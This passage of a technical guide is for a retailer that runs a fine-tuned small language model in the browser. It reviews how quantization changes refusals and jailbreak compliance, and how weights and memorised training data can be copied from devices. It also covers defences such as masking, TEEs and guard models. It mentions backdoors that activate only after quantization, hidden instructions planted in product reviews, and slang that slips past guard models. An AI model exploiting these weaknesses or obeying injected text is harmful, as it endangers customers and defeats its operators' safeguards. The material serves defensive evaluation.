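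The size of the errors alone does not explain the change in behavior. The real 4-bit build of Llama lowered compliance with jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points, while the six shuffled and noise builds, with errors of similar size, lowered it by an average of only 1.1. The mirror build raised compliance by 3.7 points, though that could be chance. Adding half the real error lowered compliance by 5.8 points, and adding twice the error lowered it by 17.8. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern in reverse.

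So the direction of each shift seems to depend on the particular errors. The evidence for this is weaker for Llama, because its three shuffled builds averaged almost half the real shift, and six random builds is a small sample. The half-error build is the most worrying result for a developer because it barely changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text, so a standard quality check would probably miss the change in refusals.

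### Why the results disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya agree on more than their headline results suggest. In both studies, neither the number of bits nor the quality score predicted how refusals would change. Both also found little change with Q4_K_M. Judged refusals changed by at most 2.7 points across Kadadekar's six models, and Kaya found no significant shift in either model tested in that format.

Kadadekar and Kaya disagree about AWQ and GPTQ. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. Kaya found no clear change with AWQ and 5.2 points *less* compliance with GPTQ. They used different prompts, quantization software and ways of counting refusals, and only Kaya compared the AWQ and GPTQ builds with the original model running in the same program.

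Evidence from other models suggests that AWQ doesn't usually destroy refusals. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested 4-bit AWQ builds of nine models. In seven of them, harmful prompts succeeded no more often than before. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

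Quantization reduces refusals, but keyword detectors exaggerate the drop. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights, using NF4, a 4-bit format from the bitsandbytes library. Two people labelled 100 replies, including some chosen because they were hard to classify. An ordinary keyword list caught only a third of the refusals to harmful requests, partly because one family of models used curly apostrophes, which the list lacked. With an improved list, measured refusals fell by 4.7 points across all eight models. After correcting for errors revealed by the human labels, the team estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful replies rose by 2.6 points. This assumes that the detectors make the same mistakes before and after quantization, which the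 sample was too small to confirm.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used NF4 in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, with 100 harmful prompts and a keyword detector. The models they tested included Llama 3.2 1B, so there are now results for several 4-bit builds of that model.

| 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B | Source | How they counted refusals | Change in refusal rate (points) |
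|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | Banterhearts | Keywords | −3 |
| AWQ | Kadadekar | Keywords | −62 |
| GPTQ | Kadadekar | Keywords | −68 |
| GPTQ | Banterhearts | Language model | −44 |
| NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | Improved keywords | −0.4 |
| NF4 | Li and colleagues | Keywords | +11 |

The last figure comes from 21 changed answers. Only 5 were lost refusals, so the other 16 must have been new refusals. Li and colleagues call this severe degradation, although the compressed model refused more often overall. Some of the new refusals may have been miscounted, because their detector treated any reply containing words like "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal.

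The large drops therefore probably come from Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds and the software that ran them, rather than from 4-bit rounding in general. But a developer who shipped those files with that software would still get the same drops.

### Model size and pruning

Browsers need small models, and compression may change small models more than large ones, but the evidence is mixed. In tests by Li and colleagues, NF4 quantization changed 21 of 100 answers in Llama 3.2 1B and only 6 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, it changed only 5 answers in Gemma 2 2B and 18 in Mistral 7B, which lost nine refusals.

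*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3 and found that 4-bit rounding slightly lowered the rate of harmful replies in the 1.7B and 8B models and left it unchanged in the 4B. The paper also measured how well safety-related words inside the model separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones before it began to reply. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two larger models' scores hardly changed, but the 1.7B model's score fell from 0.895 to 0.854, so it lost some of this internal signal without becoming more harmful in that test.

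How firmly a model refused before compression may matter more than its size. SmolLM2-1.7B was the largest of the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested, and its non-refusal rate rose the most, by 18.5 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had refused 99.8% of the prompts at 16 bits, changed by less than a point. A model that refuses firmly has fewer prompts on which refusing and complying are almost equally likely, so rounding changes fewer of its responses.

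If so, the retailer has reason to worry, because fine-tuning may already have weakened its model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) links that loss to new content in the training data, not to the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as quantization. But the compression studies mostly tested chat models as their makers released them, so they don't show how rounding will affect the retailer's fine-tuned model.

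Pruning, another way to compress a model, sets some weights to zero. Li and colleagues removed the 10% or 20% of weights closest to zero. In the example group, 0.008 would be removed first. Out of 100 prompts, Llama 3.2 1B lost 9 refusals at 10% pruning and 14 at 20%, compared with 5 under NF4. Gemma 2 2B lost none at 10% and 2 at 20%. With so few prompts, differences of a few refusals could be chance. The retailer has little to gain from pruning anyway, because scattered zeros save no space in an ordinary model file.

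### A release test for each build

The retailer should give the same prompts to its fine-tuned 16-bit model and to every build it plans to ship, with the same instructions and in the runtime its customers will have. If the 4 GB original won't fit in a browser, the retailer can run it in desktop llama.cpp and run the 4-bit build both there and in the browser. Comparing the two desktop runs shows the effect of rounding, and comparing the two 4-bit runs shows the effect of the software. An 8-bit build is a useful control because it shows how many answers change when the model is almost the same as the original.

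Runtime settings can also affect refusals. Some runtimes save memory by compressing the KV cache, which holds the model's working record of the conversation. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that this compression removed 15.2% of Mistral 7B's refusals but raised its perplexity by only 3%. Abbas and colleagues found that, with one 8-bit method, changing which questions were batched together changed up to 6.4% of a model's multiple-choice answers. The retailer should therefore send its prompts one at a time, as a customer would.

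The harmful prompts should include both plain requests and jailbreaks, because Kaya's Llama build shifted on jailbreaks. Compression can also change how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Across the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 4-bit rounding hardly changed the average rate of these refusals, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The retailer should also repeat its product questions and read the replies to the end. One of Kaya's 4-bit builds failed to stop after 10.5% of its answers to harmless prompts and invented the user's next message, which a refusal test could easily miss.

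A person should read every pair of replies whose label changed, without knowing which build wrote which. Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama shows how to compare the results:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original refused | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The two versions agree on 333 of the 400 prompts, which provide no evidence of a shift. Among the other 67, the 4-bit build stopped complying with 54 and started complying with 13, so its compliance rate fell by (54 − 13) ÷ 400, or 10.3 percentage points. If rounding had no overall effect, each of the 67 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would be about 1 in 2.2 million (exact McNemar test).

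The retailer's results will probably be less clear. Suppose the original complies with 60 of 300 harmful prompts and the build with 69, a rise of three percentage points. If 13 answers changed for the worse and 4 for the better, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. If 30 changed for the worse and 21 for the better, chance would do so about 26% of the time, and the true change could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. The retailer should decide in advance how large a rise it would accept and use enough prompts to rule out a larger one. If it tests several builds, it should also require stronger evidence from each, for example by multiplying each probability by the number of builds.

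This comparison uses one reply per prompt, and the model always chooses the most probable token. If the shop's assistant will sample its replies at random, the retailer should also run each prompt several times with the real settings, because a single sampled reply could easily miss a failure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) and found that, for between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts, a model refused under some combinations and complied under others.

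The retailer should run these tests even if it trusts the source of its base model, because an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after quantization.

If a build fails, the retailer can try another format before retraining the model. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, but that would increase the retailer's download from 1.1 GB to about 2.1 GB. Q4_K_M would add only about 0.1 GB, and its record in both studies makes it a sensible first choice for a shop that uses LlamaWeb. If the retailer also offers a smaller model to customers with iPhones, it needs to test that model separately.

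## Copying the model from the user's device, and the defences

The build that passes the retailer's tests goes to every visitor, including those who want to copy the model. To produce a token, the runtime multiplies the visitor's text, in numerical form, by the model's weights, which requires the graphics chip to read those weights. The browser runtimes that Levine and colleagues compared all load the weights into memory through WebGPU, so the page has to deliver them in a form that the visitor's machine can use and the visitor can copy or alter.

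The retailer could encrypt the file to protect the weights on the file host and on the way to the visitor. But the page needs the key to decrypt the file, so the visitor's machine receives the key too and holds the decrypted weights in memory. Releasing the key only to customers who log in would keep strangers out, but those customers would still receive both the file and the key. *The Web-CLI* (2026) describes a chat application that keeps working without a network once the browser has stored the model. An application like that must keep any key it needs on the device.

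Encryption still makes copying slower and harder, and it may stop people who would only have saved an ordinary file.

### What happened to models in phone apps

Phone apps have carried models for years, and researchers have tested how easy those models are to copy. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all.

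The team then tried to copy encrypted models with an attack they call unsophisticated. They report a success rate of 66% for protected apps, but the sample was small. They chose 82 apps and could get the model to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62%. The other 11 may not have been any safer, since the team attributed these failures to the limits of its own tool. Many developers had bought the same models, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

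One of the apps ran its model much as a web page would, in a browser window inside the app, where encrypted JavaScript decrypted the weights and did the computation. The team's usual method failed on this app, but they recovered the weights with another. They also recovered the models from a loan app that had encrypted them several times.

Someone who copies a model can run it without understanding the file. *DeMistify*, by Ren, Zuo and colleagues, describes a tool that runs a copied model with the app's own code. It worked on 1,250 of the 1,511 top Android apps tested, which were chosen by install numbers in September 2021. Of the 821 apps that stored their models in custom formats, 88% were still vulnerable. Similarly, someone who saves a web page's scripts together with its model may be able to run both elsewhere.

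These studies are old, and most of the models were small image classifiers. The largest model Sun and colleagues list was 20 MB. Later work has also extracted models, however. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered the model in Google's SafetyCore, an Android component that detects sensitive images, and concluded that encryption would not have been enough to protect it.

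*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes copying as a practical attack because attackers can work on their own installation of an app. It also warns that custom encryption and unusual software can make it hard to rebuild a working model from the copied file. GGUF and ONNX would give a web shop little of that protection, because both are public formats that free software can read. The survey covers phones, and most of the research it describes concerns image models, so there is much less direct evidence about language models in browsers.

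### What a copier gains

Because the base model is public, a rival who copies the shop's version gains only what the retailer added to it.

The main addition is the fine-tuning. The training is quick, but collecting and correcting the examples takes much longer, and a rival with the finished weights can skip that work. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, give a rough measure of the saving. They assumed a copier had a public base model and at most 1% of the original training data for a classification task. Fine-tuning the public model on that data gave an average accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 91.1% when the copier started from the private model's weights and used the same data.

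A rival could collect more examples by questioning the shop's assistant, and would then do better than 62.5%. The rival could do the same if the assistant ran on a server, but the retailer could then notice and limit the questions.

The copier also gets any instructions the page sends to the model. These are ordinary text, so a visitor can read them without copying the weights. If they include a rule such as "offer 15% off to customers who threaten to leave", customers can find it and use it. A password or access key in the page's code is worse, because a stranger could use it to reach the retailer's other systems.

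With a private copy, an attacker can also look for weaknesses without anyone noticing. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that identified the public models behind Android apps and used similar models to design misleading inputs. It succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. An attacker can do much of this with the base model alone, but doesn't have to guess with a copy of the shop's exact build.

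### Training data in the weights

The copy may also contain pieces of the customer letters. A model can memorise text from its training set, especially text that appears there many times, and anyone with the weights can look for it by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public base. For a piece of text x, the comparison is

score(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

where p is the probability that each model gives to the text. Suppose a letter contains the customer's name and a six-digit order number. After the name, the base model gives the right number a probability of about one in a million, as it would any six random digits. If the fine-tuned model gives it one in 20, the number has become 50,000 times more likely, and it was almost certainly in the training data.

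A server can hide these probabilities and limit how many questions a person asks, but a copier who has the model file faces neither restriction. Hiding the weights would still leave some risk. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary questions can reveal some training data, and that this is hard to prevent because the attacker needs only a working model.

It is uncertain how much private text an attacker could extract from the retailer's model. Zhou et al., Sun et al. and Ren et al. tested whether copied models worked, but did not measure how many private records they could extract from them. The retailer can run its own test by adding 20 made-up letters to the training set, each with a random order number. After training, it compares the probability the model assigns to each planted number with the probabilities of 999 other random numbers in the same sentence.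 A planted number that the model has not memorised has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so several first places among the 20 letters would be a clear warning.

A good result doesn't prove that the real letters are safe, because some of them may be easier for the model to memorise than the planted ones. Removing names, addresses and order numbers before training is more reliable, since the model can't memorise details it wasn't trained on.

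### Disguising the file

Some tools make a model harder for a copier to read by renaming its parts, adding useless layers, or changing the weights in ways that cancel out when the model runs. These tools can use extra memory, which is a serious drawback in a browser. Huang and colleagues report that ModelObfuscator slowed models by only about 1% but used about 20% more memory. DynaMO reduced the share of weights that an attack could recover, from 98.8% to 52.5%, but used 28% more memory.

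All these methods are vulnerable to a person who controls the device. The disguised model must still give the right answers, so at some point the device has to combine the altered weights and operations into the original computation, and that person can observe the result.

Another approach is to compile the model, which turns its structure and weights into machine code. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reversed this for 96 compiled models and recovered almost exact copies of the 88 that had not been quantized. For the eight quantized ones, it rebuilt models that behaved similarly, with an average accuracy of 72%. WebLLM also uses compiled code, but it keeps the weights in separate files, so compilation doesn't hide them.

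A developer can also make the weights work only inside the original app. MMGuard, another tool in the survey, derives a key from the app's signature and checks that nobody has changed the model. It slowed start-up by 50% to 69%, or about 0.45 seconds on average. But the check runs on the user's device, where the user can study it or remove it, just as they could remove a filter in a web page.

### Running the whole model in protected hardware

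A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the device cannot read. Many phones have one called Arm TrustZone. It divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, which usually handles small jobs such as storing keys. If the whole model runs in the secure world, the device can decrypt the weights there and return only the answers.

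Language models are a poor fit for TrustZone, which was meant for small jobs. In *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the computation for a 128-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B took 1.9 seconds in a development board's normal world, which could use the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed to run models. It took 30.1 seconds in the secure world, which had only the main processor. Memory is also a problem because TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of it, and clearing an 8 GB stretch took 6.4 seconds.

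*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced both delays. The system starts computing with the first layers while loading and decrypting the later ones, and it lets the secure world use the NPU temporarily. Across models and tests, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than in an unprotected version, and decoding was 1.3% to 4.9% slower.

FlexServe hides ordinary memory pages from the operating system, so it doesn't need an unbroken stretch of memory. This cut the time to reserve 8 GB to 0.57 seconds. Decoding was 3% slower on average than without protection. Wang and colleagues had rejected this approach, partly because the extra memory checks slow down other apps, by 2% on average and up to 9.8% in their tests. Wu and colleagues also measured a slowdown of about 2.5%, but their system turns the checks off when the protected model isn't running.

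Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle on this kind of hardware, but the protection has gaps. Both teams excluded physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Wang and colleagues explain that TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone with the right equipment might read the weights from the memory chips. Few shoppers would go to that trouble, but a commercial rival might, using a device it owns.

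Small developers also have no easy way to use these systems. FlexServe's secure software is signed with the device vendor's private key, so a retailer couldn't install its own version without the vendor's help. Huang and colleagues found that phones still lack a widely adopted system that can run models in a TEE across different chips and software.

A web page can't use any of these TEE defences because WebGPU and WebAssembly give it no way to place weights in a TEE or run a model there. The closest thing browsers offer is copy protection for films, in which the page passes encrypted video to a separate decryption module, sometimes backed by secure hardware. That module can't run a language model. Browsers can also store a key that scripts cannot export, but when the page uses the key to decrypt a file, it receives the unencrypted file.

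### Masking weights for the graphics chip

Some designs keep only light work in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and send the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip. The device's owner can read that chip's memory, so the TEE first masks the weights.

For example, it can send out W + ABᵀ in place of a weight matrix W. A and B are random matrices with only r columns each, so the mask ABᵀ has the same low-rank form as a LoRA adapter. The graphics chip multiplies the input X by the masked weights and returns

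X(W + ABᵀ) = XW + (XA)Bᵀ

The TEE knows A and B, so it can calculate (XA)Bᵀ and subtract it, which leaves the correct product, XW.

For an input of (1, 1) and a weight matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), the correct product is (5, 5). If A holds 1 and 2 and B holds 5 and −1, the mask ABᵀ has rows (5, −1) and (10, −2), and the masked weights have rows (8, 0) and (12, 2). The graphics chip multiplies the input by the masked weights and returns (20, 2). Inside the TEE, XA is 3 and (XA)Bᵀ is (15, −3), and subtracting this from (20, 2) gives (5, 5).

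The correction needs far less arithmetic than the full product. For one token and a square matrix of width n, the full product takes n² multiplications and the correction takes 2rn, where r is the rank. At width 2048 and rank 8, the full product takes 4,194,304 multiplications and the correction takes 32,768, about 0.8% as many.

In practice, the correction can still take longer than the matrix product. Zhou and colleagues tested a rank-4 mask on a matrix of width 768, where the correction needs about 1% of the multiplications. The graphics chip finished its part in 0.24 milliseconds, but the TEE took 9.5 milliseconds to recover the answer. Their prototype ran Python in the TEE, so better code would probably narrow the gap.

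Moving data between the two also takes time. One block of BERT-Base, a small language model, took 923 milliseconds to run under ArrowCloak, which combines several kinds of mask. The graphics chip was computing for only about 6 of those milliseconds, and nearly all the rest was spent transferring data and removing the masks.

Amulet avoids most of the transfers by masking the whole model in advance, so the TEE handles only the input and the final output of each pass. Mao and colleagues tested it on models up to GPT-2 and found that a protected model took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one. They also prove that the masked model reveals nothing about the original weights.

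### How the public base model helps the copier

Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that many ways of masking a model's weights fail when the person copying the model has the base model. They studied four: adding a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix, changing a few of its entries, shuffling its columns, and multiplying each column by a secret number. Their attack, called Collapse, worked against all four and against a combination of them.

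Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the public base model resembles the private one. Suppose a column in the base model is (0.30, 0.20) and fine-tuning changes it to (0.31, 0.19). If the TEE multiplies the column by seven and moves it to another position, the copier sees (2.17, 1.33). The first number is still about 1.6 times the second, close to the ratio of 1.5 in the base model. A real column has hundreds or thousands of entries, and their proportions are distinctive enough to match it with the right column in the base model. The copier can also use the base model to estimate how large the original numbers were.

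Low-rank masks also leave most of the information exposed. At width 2,048, a rank-8 mask disturbs only 8 of the 2,048 independent directions in which a column can vary. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the masks regularly, as some schemes do to make copying harder, can make it easier, because a copier can compare several masked versions of the same weights and see what they have in common.

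Without Collapse, the masks appeared to work, since models fine-tuned from the masked weights averaged about 40% accuracy, worse than those fine-tuned from the public base. With Collapse, the copies averaged at least 90% against every scheme, compared with 91.1% for a copier who had the real weights. The table gives the results for the two Qwen models, which are small enough for many browsers. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI whether a passage answers a question, and SST-2 whether a film review is positive. Guessing would score about 33% on MNLI and 50% on the others.

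| Model and task | Public base only | Copy made with Collapse, all four masks | Real weights | Copy made with Collapse, new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.4% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.1% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.2% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.4% | 89.3% | 91.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.6% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 67.5% |
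| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.5% | 94.9% | 96.7% | 64.0% |

Each copier also had up to 1% of the original training data. The accuracy figures come from a single run, and each task has a fixed set of answers. A shop assistant writes free text, so these scores don't measure how closely a copy would match its advice.

The last column shows a new defence from the same team, which mixes the columns and rows so that the copier can no longer match them one by one. It reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%, about what a copier could achieve without the masked weights. But on SST-2, the copy of the 0.5B model was still almost 16 points better than one made from the public base alone.

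Zhou and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for this defence, and they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, which they had not adapted to the new masks. The history of these schemes also calls for caution. ArrowCloak's designers developed it after breaking earlier masks, and Collapse then produced copies of ArrowCloak-protected models that averaged 90.3%. Zhou and colleagues did not attack Amulet, so their results neither support nor undermine its proof.

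A developer who starts from a public model could instead protect only the private part. TEESlice, which Huang and colleagues also describe, leaves a public model on the graphics chip and puts small private additions in the TEE. It also encrypts the data passing between them, because someone who could see all of an addition's inputs and outputs might work out its weights. Wang and colleagues object that TEESlice requires changes to the model and leaves some weights outside the TEE. The second objection matters less to a retailer whose base model is public, but the retailer would still need a usable TEE.

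### Keeping part of the model on a server

The retailer could keep a few layers on its own server so that the downloaded file is incomplete. The browser would run the first layers, send the resulting hidden state to the server, and continue from the output the server returns. For a model of width 2048, a hidden state at 16 bits per number takes only 4 KB, so sending it uses little bandwidth.

The delay is worse, because each token needs a round trip to the server. At 50 milliseconds per trip, a 300-token reply would take an extra 15 seconds. LlamaWeb would need about 12 seconds to write the whole reply locally on the integrated graphics chip that Song and colleagues tested, so the wait would more than double.

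This arrangement also gives up most of the benefits of running the model locally, including some of the users' privacy, because the hidden states sent to the server contain information about what they typed. The missing layers might not stay secret either, because a copier could record what the device sends and receives, then train replacements starting from the corresponding layers of the public base model.

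Keeping confidential facts on the server is better than keeping some of the model's layers there. The local model can explain how to use a descaler, while the page fetches a trade customer's prices from the server once that customer has logged in. The server can check who is asking and keep a record, and someone who copies the model gets none of the prices. When offline, the assistant can answer only questions that don't need the server.

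### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen model. The owner changes the model so that certain unusual inputs produce answers that only the owner would expect, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. The owner can do this by using the suspect product, without seeing its weights.

In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that adds watermarks to models in finished apps. They intend it for app stores, since many developers lack the skills to add watermarks themselves. The tool extracts the model, makes it editable, calculates the changes needed for the watermark without further training, and rebuilds the app. It worked on 327 of 403 Android apps (81%).

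The results come from image models. A watermark can make a model less accurate, and the 2026 survey reports a loss of up to 12.76% when the tool lacks information about the model's labels. A thief can also weaken the evidence by converting the model to another format or changing the inputs and outputs around it.

A match is stronger evidence of copying when it is less likely to happen by chance. Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes and the owner has ten secret test images. If an unrelated model had a one-in-ten chance of giving the expected answer to each, the chance of at least eight matches would be about one in 2.7 million. Eight matches would then be strong evidence of copying, provided the owner had recorded the images and expected answers beforehand.

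For a text model, the retailer could train the model to give a fixed reply to a question no customer would ask. It should check that the reply survives quantization and that the base model doesn't already give it. A rival's model resembling the base model doesn't prove copying, because the rival may have started from the same base. A watermark like this can help the retailer enforce a licence that forbids copying, but it can't stop the rival from using the file or recover private data that has leaked.

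### What not to ship

No defence reliably stops a determined visitor from copying a model's weights from a web page. The retailer should therefore assume that a stranger can read anything in the download, including the model, its instructions and the page's code.

Passwords, access keys, supplier prices, plans for new products and private rules about discounts should stay on the server. They should be left out of the training examples as well as the instructions, because the model may memorise them.

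The retailer should remove personal details from customer letters before training. Some letters identify a person even without a name, for example when a customer describes an unusual injury and how it happened. The retailer should leave those letters out or have someone write a fictional replacement.

A company also shouldn't rely on refusals to hide dangerous information. If a chemist's notes explain how to produce the most toxic gas from two products, training the model to refuse such questions won't protect the notes once someone has the weights. The training examples can tell customers never to mix the products, and what to do if they already have, without explaining how to make the gas stronger.

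What remains is mostly public product information and a helpful way of explaining it. A competitor could copy that, and the retailer may accept the loss in return for lower server costs and more privacy for its customers. But a company whose product is a specialised model should keep the fine-tuned weights on a server.

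## Controlling output on a device the user controls

A filter in the page protects a customer who uses the assistant as intended, but a user who can change the code can bypass it. The choice between local controls therefore depends on how well they prevent bad advice to customers, and how well they keep working when an outsider replaces the build or hides instructions in text the model reads.

### Fixed answers and narrow tasks

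The safest way to answer a question about mixing products is to display a warning written by a chemist instead of text from the model. The page can look for product names in the question and find the pair in a table of warnings. A shop with 200 products has 19,900 possible pairs, but the chemist can assess groups of products instead. If the products fall into eight groups by active ingredient, such as chlorine bleaches and acids, there are 36 combinations to assess, including eight for two products from the same group. The page should treat any pair that the chemist hasn't cleared as unsafe.

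The page shows this warning without running the model, so neither a replaced model file nor a hidden instruction in a product review can change it. The weakness is that the page can fail to recognise a question that needs the warning, such as one about "the kettle stuff" and "the mould spray", because neither phrase is in the table.

The page can also limit what customers ask. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, recommends offering a list of ready-made prompts where possible, which gives the developer complete control over the model's input. The shop could include a button labelled "What must I not mix this with?" that opens a fixed answer.

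In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) describes taking a lot of work away from a small model. Oliveira spent five days in April 2026 adding on-device models to Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game, using Gemma 4 E2B for stronger phones and Qwen3 0.6B for weaker ones. In the first design, the model generated a whole puzzle: the secret word, its category and difficulty, and five hints. It had to return the puzzle as JSON, a text format that programs can read.

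In 30% to 50% of early attempts, the word had the wrong number of letters. Firmer instructions with a worked example reduced this to between 10% and 15%. The models also repeated words, switched to English and gave away the answer in a hint. Sometimes they translated the JSON's labels into Portuguese, so the game's code couldn't find the hints. Generating the first seven puzzles blocked the screen for one to three minutes.

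Oliveira first dropped the category, the difficulty and two of the hints, then took every secret word from a prepared list, which eliminated the errors in the words. The model now writes only three short hints about a word it is given, and the game shows stock hints if the model fails. Oliveira attributes part of the improvement to having fewer JSON fields to get right. If each field is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are right only 32% of the time (0.85⁷), whereas two fields are both right 72% of the time.

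These rates are one developer's estimates from a short project, and they measure reliability rather than safety. Still, the retailer has a stronger reason than Oliveira to keep facts in ordinary code, because a wrong answer about bleach can injure someone, while a bad hint only spoils a game.

### Instructions to the model

The page can also give the model standing instructions, such as "Never advise combining two products." *Using the Prompt API*, a guide on Mozilla's documentation site MDN, shows how to do this with the model in Chrome by starting the session with a message in the "system" role. Apple trained its own model to follow instructions over prompts, yet still describes safety instructions as "not bulletproof". Oliveira's firmest instructions failed at least one time in ten, but they involved counting letters, which is unusually hard for a small model. The retailer's instructions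 may do better, but the retailer has to measure how often they fail.

Apple also tells developers never to put untrusted text in the instructions, so any product reviews the page uses should go in the ordinary prompt. This separation helps only if the model has learned to prioritize instructions over other text. The retailer's fine-tuning may have weakened that tendency, so leaving the reviews out would be safer.

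### Constrained decoding

An instruction makes an unwanted format less likely, whereas constrained decoding rules it out. At each step, the model gives every token t in its vocabulary a probability p(t). The runtime works out which tokens the required format allows next, gives all the others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p'(t) = p(t)/S if t is allowed, and p'(t) = 0 if it is not

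where S is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a customer asks about the descaler and the bleach spray, and the format has a field called "safe_together" that accepts only "yes", "no" or "unknown". If each of these is a single token, the probabilities might change like this:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | 0 |
| yes | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| no | 0.12 | 0.30 |
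| unknown | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.40, so the runtime divides each by 0.40 to make them total 1. The page will now always get valid JSON, but the most likely value is the one that could poison the customer. The format limits which answers the model can give but doesn't ensure that they are true. When asked for a five-letter word, one of Palabrita's models returned "ventana", which has seven letters, in valid JSON. A stricter format could have required five letters, but it would still have allowed a made-up word.

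The format should also include an option for not answering. Without "unknown" in the list, the model in this example would have to choose between "yes" and "no", and "yes" would have a probability of two thirds.

Constrained decoding is more useful when the model's output only selects from content the developer has already checked. The shop's model could return the question type and the products' catalogue numbers, and the page would look up the answer. A developer in the Apple forum thread *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* proposes the same design for a sports app, where the model would return a player's verified ID and the app would fill in the facts. With this design, a hidden instruction could make the model pick the wrong entry but couldn't make it write new advice.

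### Guard models that fit in a browser

Some questions need a free-text reply, which a table can't supply. A guard model is a second model that labels a question or reply as acceptable or not. The best-known guard models have billions of weights, but some recent ones are small enough to download with a web page.

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small guards to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B. They tested them on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, all in English. A 66-million-weight guard based on DistilBERT flagged 77.1% of the harmful prompts (its recall) and raised false alarms on 10.3% of the harmless ones. A half-billion-weight guard based on Qwen2.5 flagged 70.8%, with 3.8% false alarms. The original 8B guard flagged 73.6%, with 4.8% false alarms, so the small guards performed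 almost as well. On a six-core desktop processor, the DistilBERT and Qwen2.5 guards took 24 and 128 milliseconds per prompt, respectively. At 8 bits per weight, they would add about 66 MB and 500 MB to the shop's 1.1 GB download.

For other languages, the smallest model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has 600 million weights and covers 119 languages and dialects. The report measures accuracy by F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

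F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

In English, the small Qwen3Guard averages 88.1 out of 100 on prompts and 82.0 on replies. The prompt average is inflated because it takes the better result from the guard's strict and loose modes on each test set. Anyone deploying the guard has to choose one mode, and either alone averages about 85 on prompts. On one multilingual set of prompts, the strict mode scored 90.2 in English but averaged 72.2 across 30 less common test languages.

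A guard can also miss unsafe content written in local slang. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a guard that the Singapore government runs, gives an example in which Singaporean acronyms and slang got unsafe content past both a model's own refusals and a commercial filter. A shop's customers also have their own names for products, which a guard may not recognize.

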